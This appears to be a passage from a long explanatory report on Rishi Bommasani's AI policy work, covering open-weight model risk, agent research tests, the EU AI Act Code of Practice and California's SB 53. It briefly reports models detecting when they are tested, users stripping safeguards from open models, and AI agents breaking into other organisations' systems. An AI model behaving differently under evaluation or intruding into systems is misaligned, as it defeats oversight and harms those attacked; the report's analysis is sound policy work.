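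Waiting for evidence also risks letting people be harmed first. The paper's own example, where the evidence was strongest, supports this worry. By the time researchers could show that open image models made sexual abuse imagery easier to produce, people had produced vast amounts of it, and Kapoor and colleagues judged technical fixes for the models already in circulation "hard or impossible".

### Is the evidence still thin?

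Measurement of these risks doesn't seem to have improved much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune a model and remove its protections. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past its safeguards. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The framework therefore calls for new evaluations when set triggers occur.

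Models have changed a great deal since early 2024, so the reassuring results from that time are weak evidence about today's risks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This precaution doesn't measure marginal risk, but users could remove such safeguards from an open model.

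In cybersecurity, the assumptions in step six look weaker. Capable models can now assist with or automate work that once took specialised teams, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Defenders can use them to find and patch flaws faster, but the foundation expects this to be much harder for organisations with fewer resources than for large companies. The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would invest in such tools, and many may not be able to. This evidence does not separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

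Open models are now close behind closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the lag at about four months in *The state of open source AI* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI gives the same estimate. An open model adds little risk if a closed one could already do the same thing. But if closed models' safeguards work reasonably well, people who would misuse an ability may first get it when an open model is released, and four months is a short time to prepare. The marginal risk therefore depends heavily on how good those safeguards are, which the 2024 paper urged researchers to test rather than assume.

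Many of the most popular open models are now Chinese. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. A business that builds its products on a foreign model may find it hard to replace later, so dependence is a concern as well as misuse. The 2024 framework deals with deliberate misuse, so it offers little guidance on dependence.

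### STABL and the case for resilience

Bommasani's latest position starts from the expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. He set it out with Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also of Princeton, on 10 November 2026, when they announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues offer four theses:

- AI is a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly.
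- The speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress.
- Institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one, and resilience should become central.

The essay places these views on a two-by-two chart, based on how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who take only the potential seriously are "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles. The essay puts many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want to fit AI into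 existing professions and rules. STABL aims to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, that would mean accepting that clinical trials limit how fast AI can deliver new drugs, and then asking how to make trials faster.

The chart is a little unfair to people who want to slow AI down. Someone may favour a slower pace because institutions adapt slowly, and the essay itself acknowledges that delay "can buy valuable time". The bottlenecks also hold some users back more than others. A criminal with a downloaded copy of a new model doesn't have to wait for regulators or retrain staff before using it, as a hospital does. Criminals face other bottlenecks, such as the laboratory skills needed to make a pathogen, but harmful uses may still spread faster than beneficial ones.

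That is also a reason to take resilience seriously. If almost anyone will be able to get capable models, the main defence can't be keeping them from people who would misuse them. It can't be alignment either, since users can undo alignment in an open model. Society then has to be able to withstand some misuse, which is roughly what the 2023 brief meant by acting downstream. The weak point in this argument is that availability depends partly on policy. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but a later government could choose differently.

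The essay calls resilience the most neglected defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that there is little discussion of how to prepare society for AI. The OpenAI Foundation now plans to fund some of this preparation. It intends to support protective equipment and cleaner indoor air against biological threats, and to help organisations with small security budgets defend themselves against cyberattacks.

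### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

STABL also plans to study whether AI will soon automate AI research, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI is improving fast, and open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes its first test, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store at the team's request.

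Research went less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Bommasani was one of the study's 24 authors but not part of the core team. One of the submitted papers was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to produce a paper. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result.

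The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the team fixed, but both papers failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers' initial ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The team also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions. It made most of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

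Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the submissions, and had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and also that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others can judge. The low scores and detailed criticisms make it unlikely that bias alone explains the result, but the study can't show how often agents fail or whether they would do better on less ambitious questions.

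*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes a test in which an agent running a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also has to choose what to study. The agent sends its five best questions to another agent for a single critique, decides which advice to take, and later has two hours to revise its paper after a review. The human organiser received no permission requests during the runs, which fits the CRUX finding that agents can handle the practical side of research on their own.

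AI has done much better where a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes changes to algorithms and automatic tests pick out the good ones. It improved results on mathematical and computing tasks. Agents have also beaten human experts at optimising small language models. A research paper is much harder to score automatically, and the co-authors disagree about why the agents failed at that task. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or stuck to an early conclusion.

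## What should the law require of AI developers?

Bommasani's most consistent advice to lawmakers is to make developers disclose more about their models. He and his co-authors gave this advice to the EU in 2023 and to California in 2025. Both now have laws that require disclosure, but in the EU most of the information goes to regulators and business customers instead of the public.

### Grading companies against a draft

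*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) graded ten developers on how well they already met the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the day after Parliament adopted it in June 2023. The draft had 22 requirements for foundation models. The team scored each developer from 0 to 4 on the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information, for a maximum of 48 points.

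Hugging Face and BigScience came first with 36 points for BLOOM. Google's PaLM 2 got 27, GPT-4 got 25 and Meta's LLaMA got 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Anthropic, with 7, and the German company Aleph Alpha, with 5, scored lowest, according to DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act*. Many developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing.

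Open and closed developers had different strengths. EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and compute, while Google earned 11 of 12 on the deployment requirements. Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was feasible, partly because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it combines a closed developer with an open one, and the study found that open release makes some deployment duties harder to meet.

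The grades also don't show that anyone was breaking the law, since the Act was still a draft. The team wrote its own scoring rules where the text was vague, and said its reading was not a genuine legal interpretation. It left out some of the most demanding requirements because it couldn't assess them from outside, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores suggest.

### Which models should face stricter rules?

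By late 2023 the negotiations had stalled over foundation models. Parliament wanted binding requirements, while France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation". One possible compromise was to put light duties on all models and heavier ones on a smaller group. Bommasani considered how to choose that group in *Drawing Lines*, an essay he wrote alone.

Lawmakers can sort models by compute, capability or impact. Compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Capability is what the model can do in tests. It is closer to what regulators care about, but measuring it requires good tests. Impact is how widely people use the model, which nobody knows until after release.

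Bommasani favoured basing the stricter requirements on a model's impact. In December 2023 he and four Stanford colleagues proposed that every commercial developer register its models and publish a transparency report covering data, compute, energy, risks and test results (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Models with a large demonstrated impact would also face outside audits, security requirements and a system for reporting harms. The new EU AI Office would set the threshold, using measures such as the number of customers, users or applications built on a model. The five presented this as a compromise between the negotiators, not as their ideal law.

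They rated the cost of most of the basic disclosures as "minimal", but they counted only the technical work, not the lawyers. For training data, legal exposure may well cost more than the technical work, as they partly acknowledged.

In a paper for the negotiations, Google (2023) objected to tiers altogether, arguing that neither the size nor the popularity of a model predicts its risk and that the law should regulate high-risk uses instead. This is a fair objection to treating user numbers as a measure of danger. But companies that build applications may be unable to fix a flaw in the model they all build on, so rules on uses alone would not be enough.

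The final Act relies mainly on compute to identify models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains. The AI Office can also consider test results and user numbers. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) reports that an estimated eight models exceeded the threshold when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

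The best measure depends on the harm. If a model could help someone build a weapon, regulators need to act before millions of people use it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends compute as a first filter, followed by tests and risk assessments. If the concern is that hospitals and employers all depend on the same model, the number of users is a more useful measure, and a compute threshold could miss a widely used model that took little compute to train.

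The Act has the same two-tier structure as the Stanford proposal, but this is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it, because the Spanish presidency was already pushing for two tiers. One clear difference is in public disclosure. Of the 25 requirements for general-purpose models that Bommasani and colleagues counted in the final Act, only one makes developers publish information specific to these models, a summary of the training data. The Act also left out the proposal's access for outside auditors and its channel for users and other third parties to report harms.

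### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act states its duties in general terms, so the AI Office had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that spells them out. The Commission's list, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), names Bommasani as vice-chair for transparency in the first of four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a Spanish AI researcher, was the co-chair for transparency. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the Commission had appointed him "an independent chair to oversee implementation of the EU AI Act", but his and Oliver's job was to draft a chapter of the voluntary code. The AI Office supervises compliance.

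The chapter appears under both their names in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It has three measures. Developers that sign must document each model and keep old versions of the documents for ten years. They must give the relevant parts to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. They must also protect the records from errors and tampering. A standard form lists what to write down, and different readers get different amounts of detail:

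| Reader | What they receive | Example: size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Items it requests and needs for a stated legal purpose | The number of parameters, to at least two significant figures |
| National authorities | Items requested through the AI Office | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Companies building on the model | Items marked for them, without having to ask, and answers to further necessary questions, normally within 14 days | The same range |
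| The public | Contact details for requesting information | Nothing required |

The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing more. That is weaker than the public disclosure Bommasani had spent two years arguing for, but he and Oliver had little room to go further. Their chapter implements two provisions of the Act that require disclosure to regulators and business customers, and a voluntary code can't add a legal duty to inform everyone else. Confidential disclosure has some value, since a company may tell a regulator things it would never tell a competitor, but researchers and journalists can't check information that they never receive.

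By September 2026, twenty-one organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the full Code, according to the list on the European Commission's web pages, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

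### Enforcement begins

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the stronger powers if talks are not enough.

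Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already raised the possibility of model recalls.

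In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and calls from civil society for full enforcement. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December. The requests to the companies dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring, so they provide little evidence of how well Bommasani's chapter works.

### From a California report to SB 53

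In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Bommasani had criticised for its effect on open models, and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Bommasani and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers of its June 2025 report, which had more than 20 contributors. The report sets out principles and does not endorse any particular bill.

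Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It follows some of the report's recommendations more closely than others:

| Topic | The California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should publish more about their data, safety and security practices, testing and effects on society | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments; it does not require them to disclose training data or effects on society |
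| Third-party assessment | Outside evaluators should have legal protection, including a safe harbor | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; no safe harbor |
| Whistleblowers | Protection could extend to contractors and to dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, including when they report a danger that breaks no law |
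| Incident reporting | The government should collect reports of harm, starting with a narrow set | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; the public can report them too |
| Thresholds | Compute is useful but works best with other measures; a company's size alone is a poor guide | Compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties |

There is good evidence that the report influenced the law. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that the working group "recommended sound principles", and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented the transparency duties he added in July 2025 as a response to the report. The same amendments added incident reporting. But the whistleblower protections were in the bill before the group published even a draft. The compute threshold matches one in SB 1047 and in President Biden's 2023 order, so it probably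 didn't originate with the report either. The recommendations were joint, so this evidence doesn't show how much Bommasani contributed personally.

The law is also narrower than the report. Its framework and incident rules deal mainly with catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, while the report's case for transparency also covered more ordinary harms. The report gave compute a larger role in setting thresholds than Bommasani had in 2023, though it still described measuring impact as promising.

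### Can companies quietly change their promises?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot suspend SB 53 by itself; only a court or Congress could do that.

A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether companies' explanations of such changes let readers see what had changed. It compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, some from before the law, and traced 710 commitments. Four of the developers' explanations were announcements, while others were lists of changes.

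Of the material changes for which companies had published an explanation, 64% were "silent", meaning that the explanation did not reveal the kind of commitment that had changed, the direction of the change, or both. On a looser standard, which counts a change as disclosed if the explanation mentions the kind of commitment, 30% were silent. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–24. It dropped the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

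Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those as changes lowers the share to about 48%, so the frameworks did not simply get weaker. Still, it is concerning that companies were more likely to stay silent about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%).

These figures are approximate. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. A company's silence also doesn't prove that it meant to hide something or breached SB 53. The silent share was slightly higher for revisions made after the law took effect (67% against 60%), but eight revisions are too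 few to show what effect the law had.

A company can justify revising its framework without listing what it revised. Zhu proposes that the law require such a list, which would be an easy addition to SB 53. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but it did not for its largest one.

### What counts as evidence?

Bommasani was first author of a July 2025 paper in *Science*, "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", with 19 co-authors. It argues that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers.

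Bommasani told Stanford HAI that public health relies mostly on observed evidence, while economic policy also allows theory and forecasts, and that AI needs a standard that balances the two. The California report similarly accepts simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries alongside records of actual harm. Neither Bommasani nor the report gives a rule for how much evidence would justify a particular restriction. In a 2025 paper of his own, Bommasani argues that the NeurIPS conference should lead efforts to establish what scientists agree on.

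Critics worry that demands for evidence will become a reason to do nothing. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that tobacco companies had used such demands to delay regulation, and that AI companies control much of the information needed to show that their products are harmful. A government that requires proof before it regulates may therefore depend on evidence that the companies have no reason to supply.

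The *Science* paper largely avoids this trap, because the policies it recommends are meant to produce the missing evidence. A government can require developers to report accidents without first proving that their models are dangerous. Casper and his co-authors favour similar rules. The remaining disagreement is about stronger measures, such as blocking a release. Governments may have to decide on these before the evidence is available, and a general call for evidence is no guide to when they should act.

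There is also little evidence about whether the policies work. In the same interview, Bommasani called most AI policy ideas "highly speculative" and said of current efforts, "I have no idea if we're making language models safer." The same uncertainty applies to disclosure laws, including the ones he helped to shape.

### Four common tools and their limits

"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem", a 2024 law review article, examines whether governments could make four popular proposals for regulating AI work. Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence led the article, and Bommasani co-wrote it. A proposal can fail because it is poorly suited to the harm it is meant to prevent, or because it puts one public goal in conflict with another. For example, checking a hiring system for racial bias may require data about race that privacy rules discourage a company from collecting.

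Each of the four tools has practical problems. Disclosure helps only if someone can check the information and act on it. Officials who run a register have to decide what counts as an AI system and when an updated model is a new one. Licensing requires an agreed test of safety, and can protect big companies from competitors that can't afford the process. Auditors also need agreed standards, and they have a reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays them.

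The article does not reject regulation. The 2023 Stanford proposal took two of its ideas from this work, independent audits and reports of harm from people outside the company. But the article's warning applies to transparency laws, Bommasani's preferred remedy, because they need officials with the skill and money to check what companies tell them. The 2023 compliance study had also urged the EU to provide both.

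In 2025 Bommasani suggested that changing business incentives might sometimes work better than regulation. He told Stanford HAI that markets can be "more nimble" if governments are slow, and "more durable" because they survive a change of administration. For example, a large customer could refuse to buy a model without results from outside testing. The argument is plausible where buyers know what to ask for and can switch to another developer, but buyers may also prefer a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

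Companies have a mixed record of keeping promises that no customer or regulator holds them to. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, although some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

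Market pressure also does little for people who aren't customers. A business can make disclosure a condition of buying a model, but a writer whose book is in the training data can't, because they aren't buying one.
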